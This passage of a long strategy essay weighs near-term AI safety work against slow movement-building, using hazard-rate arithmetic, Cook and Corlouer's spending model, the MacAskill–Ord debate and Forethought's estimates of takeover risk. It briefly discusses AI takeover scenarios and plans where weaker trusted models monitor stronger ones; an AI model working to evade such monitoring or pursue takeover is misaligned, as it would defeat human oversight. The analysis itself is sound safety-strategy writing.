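Twice as many researchers will probably not do twice as much good, because the first ones take the most promising projects. Suppose, for illustration, that the good a movement does is the square root of the resources it uses, so that doubling the resources gives 1.4 times the good. If the movement uses all its resources at once, this halves the effective growth rate. Growth of 10% a year then gives an effective rate of 0.048, which is barely above the lower hazard rate, and growth of 25% gives 0.112, which is below the higher one.

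Diminishing returns also make it wasteful to use everything at once. If the square-root rule applies to each year's work separately, the best plan is to use a constant fraction of the remaining resources each year, which standard optimisation puts at roughly 2*h* − *g*. At the higher hazard rate, this is about 25% a year if resources grow at 10%, and about 12% a year if they grow at 25%. So even when resources grow faster than the hazard rate, the movement should use a substantial share of them for direct work now and let the rest grow. At the lower hazard rate the formula gives a negative fraction, because in this simple model a movement that can grow forever should keep putting off its work.

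*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the same trade-off for money in much more detail. A hypothetical funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk and can spend it on research, spend it on influence over AI developers, or save it. Research and influence accumulate, with diminishing returns, and together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. The model weights the chance of success in each possible arrival year by the probability that AI arrives that year, and finds the spending schedule that gives the highest overall chance.

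In most of their scenarios, the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital a year. They thought the AI risk community was spending at most 3% in 2022. If making AI safe is moderately difficult, the best rate over the first decade is about 30% a year if the median arrival date is 2030, 12% if it is 2040 and 10% if it is 2050. These rates assume that capital grows at 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5% over ten years. If capital grows more slowly, the funder should spend less each year because it will have less to draw on later, but still more than the community was spending.

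The model behind this result compares spending with saving, not near-term work with movement-building. Its stock of research includes skilled safety researchers, so paying to train them counts as spending. Saving means investing money or persuading more people to earn and donate it. The result is therefore evidence against holding cash for a decade, but it gives little help in choosing between a three-month project and a five-year training programme.

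The numbers also come from guesses about things nobody has measured, such as how quickly returns diminish. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model of when to spend, in which the best rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. Its creator said flatly that the model isn't correct. Both models imply faster spending when timelines are short, but they differ widely on how much faster.

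Cook and Corlouer found one situation in which a funder who expects AI soon should still save for later. If success is unlikely in the near term whatever happens, but a few decades of preparation would reach the steep part of the S-curve, the funder may do best to bet on having those decades. The bet makes sense only if other catastrophes are unlikely and influence over AI either stays affordable or doesn't matter much. It is only occasionally the best strategy in their model.

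### A hazard rate that changes over time

A constant hazard rate makes the risk of lateness look smaller than Ord thinks it is over the next decade or so, and larger after that. His March forecast, with its 2038 median about twelve years away, implies the following average rates:

| Years from March 2026 | Survival probability at the end | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.9 | 0.035 |
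| 3–5 | 0.8 | 0.059 |
| 5–12 | 0.5 | 0.067 |
| 12–100 | 0.1 | 0.018 |

The hazard rises for some years and then falls a long way. Movement growth of 10% a year, or 0.095 as a continuous rate, exceeds it in every period, so for Ord the case for growing a movement first holds until growth slows or diminishing returns set in.

Others expect a higher hazard that also rises at first. Under the forum version of Ord's Forethought essay, one commenter gave a 25% chance that full automation of AI research would arrive within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. That is an average hazard of 0.115 for the first half of the period and 0.162 for the second. Growth of 10% a year loses to both. (Full automation of AI research could come well before transformative AI, so the rates for the later event would be lower.)

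Someone who is unsure which forecaster is right should discount the distant future less heavily than the average of the forecasters' hazard rates would suggest. Suppose she gives even odds to the two constant rates in the first table, 0.045 and 0.173. Her hazard rate for the coming year is their average, 0.109. If eight years pass and AI still hasn't arrived, she should raise the probability she gives the lower rate to 74%, which reduces her hazard rate to 0.079.

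This can change whether it is worth waiting to use a movement that grows 10% a year. For the person who is unsure between the two rates, delaying its use by one year multiplies its expected value by 0.99, a slight loss, but delaying by ten years multiplies it by 1.06. The later gain comes from the scenarios where AI turns out to be slow. Comparing growth with the hazard one year at a time can therefore mislead her when the hazard is about to fall, so she needs to compare them over the whole period.

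The shape of the forecast can matter more than its median. Suppose two people both see an even chance of transformative AI within two years. The first expects the hazard to stay that high indefinitely. The second thinks that if AI doesn't arrive in the current burst of progress, it has hit some obstacle, and the hazard will fall to 0.05 a year. A tenfold return after eight years is then worth 0.6 times as much as immediate work for the first person and 3.7 times as much for the second. Someone whose short timeline depends on AI research speeding itself up in 2027 may be closer to the second person, because many years could remain if that feedback loop stalls.

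A related result of Cook and Corlouer's model is that the heaviest spending begins only after the most likely year for AI to arrive. A reader of the forum version, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, wondered whether such a counterintuitive result discredited the model. It does not necessarily do so, because in a forecast skewed toward later years, most of the probability lies after the most likely year, and a movement that keeps growing will have more to contribute then.

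### Ord's guess about how often the slow option stays best

Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best about half the time even after it is discounted. In the Forethought essay, he reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can still be better after a considerable discount. He doesn't support the guess with a survey of people's options.

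His own forecast suggests that lateness alone would overturn far fewer than half of these choices. The survival probabilities in the hazard table imply a break-even multiplier of 1.25 for a five-year project and about 1.75 for a ten-year one. An option that is several times better than the alternative would still be the better choice in either case. The second-best option may be just as slow, in which case the risk of lateness barely affects the comparison.

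The guess makes more sense once it includes the extra value Ord gives to direct work now, while AI safety is neglected. If that doubled the value of the fast option, the slow one would have to be between 2.5 and 3.5 times as good to stay ahead. About half of slow options would meet that threshold if the typical one were three times as good as the best fast alternative. Nobody has measured how much better the typical slow option is or how much extra value neglected work has, so the true share could easily be a quarter or three quarters.

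Someone with a four-year median and a constant hazard would need a multiplier of 2.4 for a five-year project and 5.6 for a ten-year one. The same doubling for neglected work raises these to 4.8 and 11. She should expect to give up many more slow options than Ord would, and to keep a ten-year plan only if it is exceptional.

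## Whether effort counts for more if AI comes soon

The fourth premise of the argument for near-term work is that effort counts for much more than usual if AI comes soon. This is separate from how likely AI is to come soon. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, and her work would do five times as much good in that case as it would otherwise. The short scenario then contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of expected good, and the longer ones together contribute 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. More than half of the good she can expect to do therefore depends on a scenario she thinks is improbable. If her work would do only half as much good in the short scenario as in the others, that scenario would contribute 0.1 units and she could almost ignore it.

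### Is the present unusually pivotal?

Some people find the premise plausible because they already believe that people alive now can do far more to shape the future than people at other times. MacAskill questioned this belief in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He called one time more influential than another if an altruist who cares about the very long run would rather give a unit of resources to someone doing direct work in the first than in the second. His scepticism about the present is an argument for slow work, because if a later time is more influential, people today should save money or build a movement so that their successors have more to use then.

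MacAskill reasoned that civilisation could last for an expected million centuries, only one of which can be the most influential. Before looking at any evidence, the chance that this century is the most influential would be one in a million, or one in 100,000 if the comparison covers only the first tenth of history. Raising the chance from one in 100,000 to one in ten would take evidence about 10,000 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. A medical trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and the case for AI as the turning point consisted of informal arguments. He compared believing the claim to dealing out a supposedly shuffled pack and finding every card in order. He thought an error in the reasoning was more likely than the claim being true, just as it is more likely that nobody shuffled the pack. He put the chance that this is the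 most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%.

He also argued that an altruist in 1600 would have done better to pass her resources on than to use them, because she could not have known about AI, or even about expected value. Much the same was true in 1990. If people keep learning, later altruists should be able to do more good with the same resources.

Ord disagreed about the starting probability. In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he argued that earlier centuries should get more of the probability, because if extinction or a permanent lock-in of one set of values happens early, it cannot happen later. He used Laplace's law of succession, a standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. After 2,000 centuries of human history, it gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for the next century. About a twentieth of everyone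 who has ever lived is alive now, so if history is measured in lives instead of years, the chance rises to about 1 in 20. A more cautious version of the rule gives 1 in 40. Ord thought the available evidence could easily lift either figure above 10%.

MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first human being would have had to think it 50% likely that she was the strongest person who would ever live, even if she knew that billions would follow. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. He also thought MacAskill's method implied that extinction or lock-in in the next century was almost impossible, before anyone had looked at the evidence.

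Ord is right that nobody can rule out a catastrophe this century by counting the centuries that would follow if it didn't happen. But he offered his own rule mainly as an illustration. He also accepted that neither man's conclusion followed from the starting probability alone without agreement on how fast that probability should decline.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) kept his conclusion but acknowledged a strong argument against it. The world economy cannot keep growing at even 2% a year for 10,000 years, because each atom in the galaxy would then have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output every year. The present burst of growth must therefore be brief, and a civilisation is more likely to discover a decisive technology while it is inventing things quickly. MacAskill replied that this makes the next few thousand years special, not the present decades.

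He has since changed his mind. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had been informally comparing predictions based on broad historical trends with predictions based on a detailed understanding of what drives those trends, and that the detailed predictions had done better on Covid, solar power and AI. He also argued that the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress, because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He wished he had tracked the results more formally and acknowledged that superforecasters don't share many of his views.

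The debate matters less to the fourth premise than it seems to, because MacAskill was comparing the present with later centuries, while a student choosing between research and a campus group is comparing 2027 with 2032. If the present is pivotal, that is a reason not to leave money to altruists in 2200. But it doesn't favor a project that produces results in one year over one that takes five, since the surge of investment that helped change MacAskill's mind covers both 2027 and 2032.

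### Fewer people now, more people later

The first argument that effort counts for more under short timelines is that AI risk will be more neglected. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects no major US government investment in AI safety research by then and no binding international agreement on transformative AI. If automation came in 2035 instead, governments and philanthropists would have had time to act, so the world would be more likely to deal with the risk of an AI takeover without help from today's safety community.

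The field's growth gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. If the field grew from its 1,100 people in 2025 at the technical side's long-run rate of 21% a year, it would have about 1,600 people in 2027 and 7,400 in 2035. If the good a field does is proportional to the square root of its size, one more person adds 2.1 times as much good in 2027 as in 2035. If returns diminish faster, so that each doubling of the field adds the same amount of good, one more person adds 4.6 times as much. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

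In his essay for Forethought, Ord makes the slightly different claim that direct work is probably more neglected now than it will be later. He compares work done at different dates, so the advantage of working now applies whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2038. Early work may even count for more if AI arrives later, because a researcher who identifies an important problem in 2026 could influence what thousands of later researchers work on. But if she spends the year on a fix that someone else would have found by 2028, her early start makes little difference in a world where AI arrives in 2038.

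Recruiting benefits from an early start too, since early recruits have longer to bring in others. If thousands of other people join the field before AI arrives, they dilute a researcher's contribution, but some of them may have joined because of a movement-builder's work. A long timeline can therefore lower the leverage of direct work while raising that of movement-building.

This holds only to the extent that members, rather than news about AI, cause the growth. A movement-builder who has already included her recruits' recruits in the return she expects from a group shouldn't also count them as a separate reason to favour long timelines.

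### Higher risk, and whether effort can still reduce it

Forethought expects the risk of an AI takeover to be higher on short timelines, mainly because progress after AI research is automated would probably be faster. AI can improve its own software more quickly than it can improve chip design or build more chip factories, and software improvement will probably be automated first. The most viable plans for preventing a takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, which works less well if each model is far more capable than the last. However, today's models learn from human writing and pick up a good understanding of human values, which may make them easier to align than whatever replaces them.

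A higher risk leaves more to reduce, but it doesn't follow that effort will reduce it by more. That depends on where the world stands on the S-shaped curve in Cook and Corlouer's model. On the standard version of such a curve, the logistic, the effect of a little extra preparation is proportional to

*s* × (1 − *s*)

where *s* is the chance of success. Suppose one person thinks humanity has a 70% chance of avoiding a takeover if AI comes soon and a 90% chance if it comes later. Her effort counts for 0.21 / 0.09, or 2.3 times as much, in the short scenario. Another person puts the chances at 10% and 40%. His effort counts for 0.09 / 0.24, or about 0.4 times as much, in the short scenario.

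Optimists and pessimists both think short timelines are more dangerous, but only optimists should focus on them for that reason. Optimists often find that most of the remaining danger comes from AI arriving early, so they concentrate on preventing a disaster in that case. Pessimists may do more good by preparing for AI to arrive later. The calculation favors short timelines because it assumes that a given effort adds as much preparation in one year as in ten.

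### A familiar world or a better-understood one

If transformative AI arrives soon, people can plan for a world much like today's. In his essay for Forethought, Ord expects that in 2028 the American president, the leading AI companies and the main AI technologies would probably be the same as when he wrote. By 2035 the leading companies may have failed in a financial crash, and American export controls may have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry. Nine years before Ord wrote, nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

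This makes short timelines a better target for work that depends on the details of the present, such as a plan for the safeguards one company should adopt next year. It has much less bearing on the value of training people. A policy paper written for the Congress of 2026 may be useless in 2035, but its author could write a new one. If anything, capable people who can change what they work on are more useful when the world is less predictable. Ord advises anyone who takes long timelines seriously to be less excited about approaches tailored to today's world.

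Longer timelines also give people more time to understand the problem. If AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, there will be 8 to 18 more years of progress in science, philosophy and related fields, according to Forethought. It notes that researchers have publicly analysed some threats, such as coups carried out with AI, in depth only in the last few years. This is MacAskill's argument about the altruist of 1600, applied to decades instead of centuries. It supports slow work because someone has to do the foundational research that produces the understanding, and because a movement needs members later on who can use it.

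### Access to the people who decide

Many people in the AI safety community work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them. Forethought thinks this gives the community substantial influence if transformative AI arrives soon, because companies are more likely to adopt its methods and take its more unusual concerns seriously. If it arrives later, a government might have taken over the most advanced projects, or China might have taken the lead. In either case, the community would probably find it harder to reach the people in charge.

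The events of 2026 support part of this argument. METR's three months inside Anthropic would have been hard to arrange at a secret government laboratory. But Anthropic kept control of what METR could publish, and it will decide what to do about METR's findings. Access of this kind also gives leverage only to the people who have it, and not to a student who knows nobody at an AI company. Delaney thinks staff at frontier companies should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if both groups agree about when AI will arrive.

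Over ten or twenty years, the movement's younger members will become more senior. A 25-year-old junior civil servant could be running a department by 2040. That is a considerable gain in influence, but it is already what makes a slow career worth pursuing, so counting it as leverage too would count it twice.

Political conditions could also improve. If transformative AI arrives before January 2029, it will arrive under President Trump, who has rejected new rules on AI. Someone whose plans depend on federal legislation may therefore have more influence if AI comes later. But the next president might be no more receptive, and safety campaigners may have lost their credibility by then because of failed predictions. This hardly affects work inside the companies, which doesn't depend on Congress.

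### Forethought's estimates

Mia Taylor and MacAskill tried to weigh many of these considerations in the January 2026 note for Forethought. Their three scenarios differ in more than the date when AI research is fully automated:

- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies almost certainly gets there first. Better software drives very rapid progress, and governments and most industries have made only limited use of AI.
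- **End of 2035.** The United States is still the likely leader, but there is a substantial chance that it is China. AI has had about a decade to spread through the economy, and progress after automation is probably slower.
- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower still, which may give people time to use large numbers of human-level AI workers to make the transition safer.

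The note distinguishes two ways of improving the long-term future. *Takeover impact* comes from making an AI takeover less likely, and *trajectory impact* from making the future better if no takeover happens:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in that value × probability of no takeover

Arguments about leverage usually cover only how much a person can reduce the risk. Taylor and MacAskill point out that preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group of people would then seize power, or if a war would ruin the future anyway. They therefore estimated, for each date, the value of a future without an AI takeover, treating it as the chance that this future would be close to the best possible. They broke that chance down into four hurdles. In each cell of the table, Taylor's estimate is on the left and MacAskill's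 on the right. Each percentage assumes that humanity has cleared the hurdles above it.

| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people gaining control of nearly everything is avoided | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
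| People reflect well on their values and can bargain with those who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| **Value of the future without an AI takeover** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

Both authors found that the future is worth most if automation comes in 2035. If it came in 2027, sudden progress would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Taylor put the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% for 2027, 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045. China is more likely to dominate if automation comes later, and both authors thought extreme concentration of power about 50% likely if China dominated.

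MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks good enough values may be rare. This doesn't affect the choice between dates, which depends only on the ratios. The 2035 future is worth 1.29 times as much as the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates (0.27 / 0.21) and 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's (0.068 / 0.044). Someone trying to prevent a takeover therefore has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if she can cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 percentage points, on Taylor's figures, or 1.5, on MacAskill's, for every point she could cut it in the 2035 scenario.

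Those thresholds don't account for how likely each scenario is. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, she should favour 2027 only if she can reduce the risk by about 2.6 or 3.1 times as much in that scenario.

Forethought concluded that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start direct work immediately should focus on shorter timelines, because they could plausibly meet the 29% or 54% threshold. It concluded that funders should look closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well by the end of 2027, with little time to set up projects or train people. A slower transition might also let funders hire AI researchers in enormous numbers. For trajectory impact, such as work to prevent coups, Forethought tentatively favoured 2045, because a takeover is less likely by default on longer timelines and it had no clear reason to think the work would achieve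 less.

They warned that with a slightly different model, or on a different day, they could easily have found the future to be worth most on short timelines. If Taylor had put the last hurdle for 2035 at 42% instead of 55%, the gap between her values for 2035 and 2027 would have vanished. MacAskill felt particularly unsure of his own figures for that hurdle. Taylor's four percentages for 2045 were also multiplied incorrectly. They give about 0.16, not 0.14, which makes the 2035 future worth about 75% more than the 2045 one, instead of the published 93%. The authors thought the numbers mattered less than the general point that preventing a takeover is worth more when the rest of the future is likely to go well.

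The estimates also assume that nearly all the value at stake lies in a near-best future that could last for a very long time. Someone who mainly wants the people alive today to survive would care most about the catastrophe row, where the three dates barely differ, so the thresholds for favouring 2027 would almost disappear.

Like a funder, a student group has to turn its resources into useful work before they can reduce any risk. When Forethought published the note, the end of 2027 was almost two years away. It is now about one year away, so a new group has very little time to affect that scenario, though an experienced researcher could still do something useful.

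### Combining leverage with lateness

The break-even multiplier in its basic form assumes that near-term work does the same amount of good whenever AI arrives. To allow for leverage, let *p* be the probability that AI arrives before a slow project pays off, and let *k* be how many times as much good near-term work does in that case as it does otherwise. If near-term work is worth 1 when AI comes later, its expected value is *kp* + (1 − *p*). A slow project that is worth *M* when it finishes in time, and nothing when it doesn't, has an expected value of *M*(1 − *p*). The two are equal when

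*M* = 1 + *kp* / (1 − *p*)

| Leverage of near-term work if AI comes soon (*k*) | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.35 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.6 | 4 |

If no work can help when AI comes soon, *k* is zero and the slow project only has to be as good as the fast one. Near-term work would be wasted in that case too, so the risk that slow work produces results too late is no reason to prefer near-term work. The people most pessimistic about short timelines therefore have the least reason to abandon slow work because of them.

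For someone trying to prevent a takeover, the earlier figures suggest a rough range for *k*. Because the field would be smaller in 2027, her effort would count for 2.1 to 4.6 times as much then as in 2035, depending on how fast returns diminish. But the future she would be protecting is worth less, and dividing by Taylor's 1.29 or MacAskill's 1.54 to account for this gives a *k* of between 1.4 and 3.6. Her view of the odds of success could then more than double *k* or cut it by more than half. A *k* of 3 is reasonable for an experienced researcher who is fairly optimistic, but hard to justify for someone who has yet to learn the field.

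The formula rests on several assumptions that are only partly true:

- A slow project is worthless if AI arrives first. If it kept 40% of its ordinary value, the multiplier for *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 3 would fall from 4 to 2.9.
- Near-term work finishes before AI arrives in every scenario. If it might be late as well, the multiplier is lower.
- Near-term work keeps its full value if AI takes longer. If half of that value is lost because the techniques go out of date, the multiplier for *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 3 falls from 1.75 to 1.25. It could also rise, because direct work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that can move on to other problems, as Forethought points out.
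- Leverage comes in only two sizes, one for early arrival and one for everything later. In reality it would change gradually from year to year.

The two claims about neglect also have different effects here. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI comes before the slow project pays off. If neglect doubles the value of near-term work only in that case, the slow project has to be 1.5 times as good as ordinary near-term work. If neglect doubles it whenever AI arrives, as Ord's version of the claim implies, the slow project has to be 2.5 times as good. Anyone who calls AI safety neglected should therefore say whether they mean that few people will have worked on it if AI comes soon, or that few people are working on it today.

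Of the hypothetical student groups described earlier, the one that added three people returned six hours of work for each hour of organising, provided its recruits had time to do that work before AI came. That is more than any multiplier in the table, so the group is worth running even at *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 3. The group that added one person returned two hours for each hour. It beats direct work at *p* = 0.2 for every *k* in the table, but at *p* = 0.5 it breaks even when *k* is 1 and does worse than direct work when *k* is higher.

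## Whether slow work can be left until later

The fifth premise of the argument for near-term work is that slow work can wait. Someone who prepares for AI to arrive soon and turns out to be wrong can still take up movement-building in 2030, but someone who spends 2027 and 2028 building a movement can't go back and do the research if AI has arrived by then. A reader replying to Delaney concluded that people should do short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later, if they still have the chance.

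This is an argument from option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until there is more evidence. Let *p* be the probability that transformative AI arrives before the postponed work would begin. Suppose near-term work is worth *A* if AI arrives that early and nothing otherwise, while slow work started today is worth *B* if AI arrives later and nothing otherwise. Postponing the slow work costs a fraction *c* of its value. The two plans are then worth:

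near-term work first, slow work later: *pA* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*B*

slow work from the start: (1 − *p*)*B*

Doing near-term work first is better when

*pA* > (1 − *p*)*cB*

If delaying slow work lost nothing, *c* would be zero, and any chance of AI arriving early would justify doing near-term work first, even if the slow work were worth a hundred times as much. That logic is sound, so whether slow work can wait depends on how large *c* is, which varies a great deal between kinds of slow work.

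### What a five-year delay costs a movement

Two hypothetical movements each start with 100 people and grow 20% a year. One starts in January 2027. The founders of the other spend five years on near-term work, then start recruiting in January 2032.

| AI arrives in January | Size of the movement started in 2027 | Size of the movement started in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 173 | Not yet started |
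| 2032 | 249 | 100 |
| 2037 | 619 | 249 |
| 2042 | 1,541 | 619 |

From 2032 on, the later movement stays 60% smaller than the earlier one. It would have to grow 44% a year to catch up by 2037. Delaney gives certain international agreements as another example of work that may need many steps in sequence.

Losing 60% of the movement's value by waiting makes the option-value argument much weaker, though not worthless. On Ord's odds, there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within the five years. To justify the wait, near-term work would have to do 2.4 times as much good if AI arrives in that period as a movement started in 2027 would do if AI arrives later. For someone with a four-year median and a constant hazard rate, the chance is 58%, and near-term work has to do only 0.43 times as much.

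Growth at 20% a year can't continue forever. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), expected a movement to grow quickly until the people who are easiest to reach had joined, and then to level off. If both movements level off at 500 people, the first gets there in late 2035 and the second in late 2040. If AI then arrives in 2042, they are the same size, and the delay has lost only some years of work in between. Postponing a movement therefore does the most damage if AI arrives in roughly eight to fifteen years, which includes Ord's median of 2038. If AI arrives much later, a movement that started late can catch up.

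### Near-term work that builds a community

The founders who wait until 2032 to recruit may attract people anyway. One reader, commenting on a copy of Ord's essay from the Global Priorities Project, argued that a movement needs something to form around. Talking about research attracts people who like to talk, while interesting research attracts people who want to do some themselves. Doing the research also teaches things that planning would not.

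If the founders' near-term work attracts enough people to grow their community by 10% a year, they will have 161 people in 2032 instead of 100, and the loss from postponing deliberate recruiting falls from 60% to 35%. Under Ord's probabilities, near-term work then has to be worth only 1.4 times as much as the movement, instead of 2.4 times.

How much near-term work helps a community depends on how people do it. A published project with three junior collaborators leaves behind a method that others can build on and three people who can run the next project. A confidential safeguard for one company may do more good if AI arrives next year, but it leaves others much less to use if AI arrives later.

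### Knowing when to switch

The option-value argument assumes that people will find out when it is safe to switch to slow work, but they may never get a clear signal. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance that AI arrives within the next three years is the same every year, so anyone who postpones slow work because of that chance will postpone it forever.

Under Ord's forecast, someone who put off building a movement because transformative AI might arrive soon could have a stronger reason to put it off again later. In March 2026, he gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years. If it hasn't arrived by March 2031, the same forecast implies a chance of about 18% over the next three years.

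Waiting makes more sense for a person whose short timeline depends on a prediction that will soon be tested. If she expects AI research to speed itself up dramatically in 2027, she will know much more by the end of 2028. A two-year delay leaves a movement that grows 20% a year about 31% smaller than it would otherwise have been at any later date, but it lets her see the evidence before she commits. She should decide in advance what would count as the speed-up stalling, because otherwise she can always find a reason to wait another year.

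### A degree loses less by waiting

Some slow investments don't compound, so delaying them loses little. In June 2026 Multiplier compared a two-year master's in public policy, starting in January 2027, with an entry-level policy job. The degree would make a graduate 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 and make no difference after that. If she assumes AI will arrive at the end of 2033, she gets seven years of work without the degree or five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, so the two options tie.

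Multiplier then replaced the single date with a rough guess from Greenblatt about when the most important decisions about AI will happen. He put 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and the rest later. With this guess, the degree came out slightly ahead. But when Multiplier tripled the weight of the years before 2029, because effort may count for more if AI comes soon, the job came out well ahead. Multiplying that weight by just over 1.2 would have been enough to put the job ahead.

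She could also work for two years and take the degree in 2029–30 if it still looks worthwhile. The table compares all three options by the importance of the decisions she could influence up to 2036, weighting each year after the degree by 1.4. It assumes that the 25% for 2029–32 is spread evenly and that the benefit of a later degree also ends in 2036.

| Plan | Greenblatt's weights | Extra weight before 2029 |
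|---|---|---|
| Degree in 2027–28, then work | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Work, then degree in 2029–30 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Work, no degree | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Postponing the degree reduces value by about 4% under the first set of weights and increases it by about 44% under the second. The option-value argument works well here because a degree taken two years late is worth nearly as much per year as one taken now, whereas a movement that starts late stays smaller than it would have been until it levels off.

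Research aimed at long timelines may even be better done later. Multiplier points out that anyone doing it today has to guess how AI will develop in a world that may be quite different.

### Ord's case for building first

Ord called this problem nearsightedness in 2014. His essay covered existential risks in general, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe. She might later learn that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have been a better approach, or that mainstream researchers would have done her work anyway. Nearsightedness is a reason to put off direct work, because she could have chosen her work better if she had waited.

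Ord listed four effects that favour starting early, including course setting, self-improvement and growth. Course setting means redirecting a community that is putting its effort in the wrong place, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means making lasting gains in skills, influence or organisation, including making a movement less likely to collapse. People can use these gains for longer if they make them earlier. Growth means work that increases the amount of work others will do later. Ord's main example was movement-building, and he thought an early hour of it could well produce a hundred extra hours of later work.

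The last effect was serial depth. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and deep research may likewise need many steps done in order. Ord was least sure about this effect. The examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead, and starting research early increases the risk of working on the wrong problem.

Ord concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and movement-building over the following decade, and more direct research on specific risks after that. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for resources such as money, advocates and political influence, because their holders can use them on whatever turns out to matter. He thought specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much if done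 early. This is almost the reverse of the fifth premise, since he thought it was direct research, not movement-building, that could wait.

He made an exception for some early research, which might be necessary to find out whether a risk was credible, to win the respect of academics, or to stop a movement from becoming too abstract to hold together. He valued this research mainly for its effects on the movement's growth and direction. He also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

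One commenter on the Global Priorities Project's copy doubted that enough time remained to justify waiting so long. If AI could arrive in 10 years or 50, and most safety research would happen after the first 20, then early work would make up a larger share of the total in the 10-year case. Another commenter replied that whoever solves the easy problems first leaves only harder ones for others, so the advantage cancels out. That reply holds only if the others have time to work on the harder problems. If AI arrives in 10 years, they won't, and the early researcher's contribution counts in full.

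### What survives on a shorter timeline

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, very close to the survey's 2040. The main difference is that twelve years have passed. In the July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said transformative AI was likely a decade away.

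Growth and self-improvement are worth much less when there is less time to benefit from them. A hundredfold return over 30 years implies growth of about 17% a year. The table shows the return at that rate over shorter periods, and how much more effective a two-year, full-time degree would have to make someone to offset the time it took.

| Years remaining | Hours produced by one early hour of movement-building | Gain in effectiveness needed to repay a two-year degree |
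|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 7% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 25% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 67% |

Movement-building still produces a good return over ten years, but its advantage over direct work is no longer large enough to assume without comparing the two. Over five years, an organiser could easily lose that advantage by recruiting people who would have joined anyway.

Nearsightedness also matters less when advanced AI is closer. Researchers in 2014 had to guess what it would look like. Researchers today can experiment on systems that may be its direct predecessors, though they still risk working on the wrong thing if advanced AI is decades away. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer guessed that 1% to 30% of research on the language models of the time would be useful if human-level AI didn't come until 2050.

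Ord's advice on course setting has held up best. In 2026 the AI safety field was training many junior researchers but few people who could supervise them. If that balance is wrong, correcting it in 2027 would do more good than correcting it in 2030, whether AI arrives in 2032 or 2045. Serial depth has become more pressing, because there may now be only ten years for research that needs ten steps in sequence.

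The case for movement-building is now weaker even on his original timetable. His 2014 essay recommended a focus on growth and direction "over the next decade", which ended in 2024, so someone who accepted all of it should by now be moving effort towards direct work.

### A model of when to spend

Ord ended the essay by suggesting that quantitative models might help. Cook and Corlouer's spending model shows what postponing work costs a funder. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level AI, which could arrive before AI transforms the world. The funder maximises

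∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e^(−*dt*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, and *Q*(*t*), which follows the S-shaped curve, is the chance that it goes well if it does. The last factor, with *d* set at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work irrelevant.

The model assumes that research lasts but influence over developers fades quickly, losing half its value in about 2.8 years as companies rise and fall. Influence also becomes more expensive as more people compete for it. Cook estimated that by 2022 a dollar bought only 60% as much influence as in 2015.

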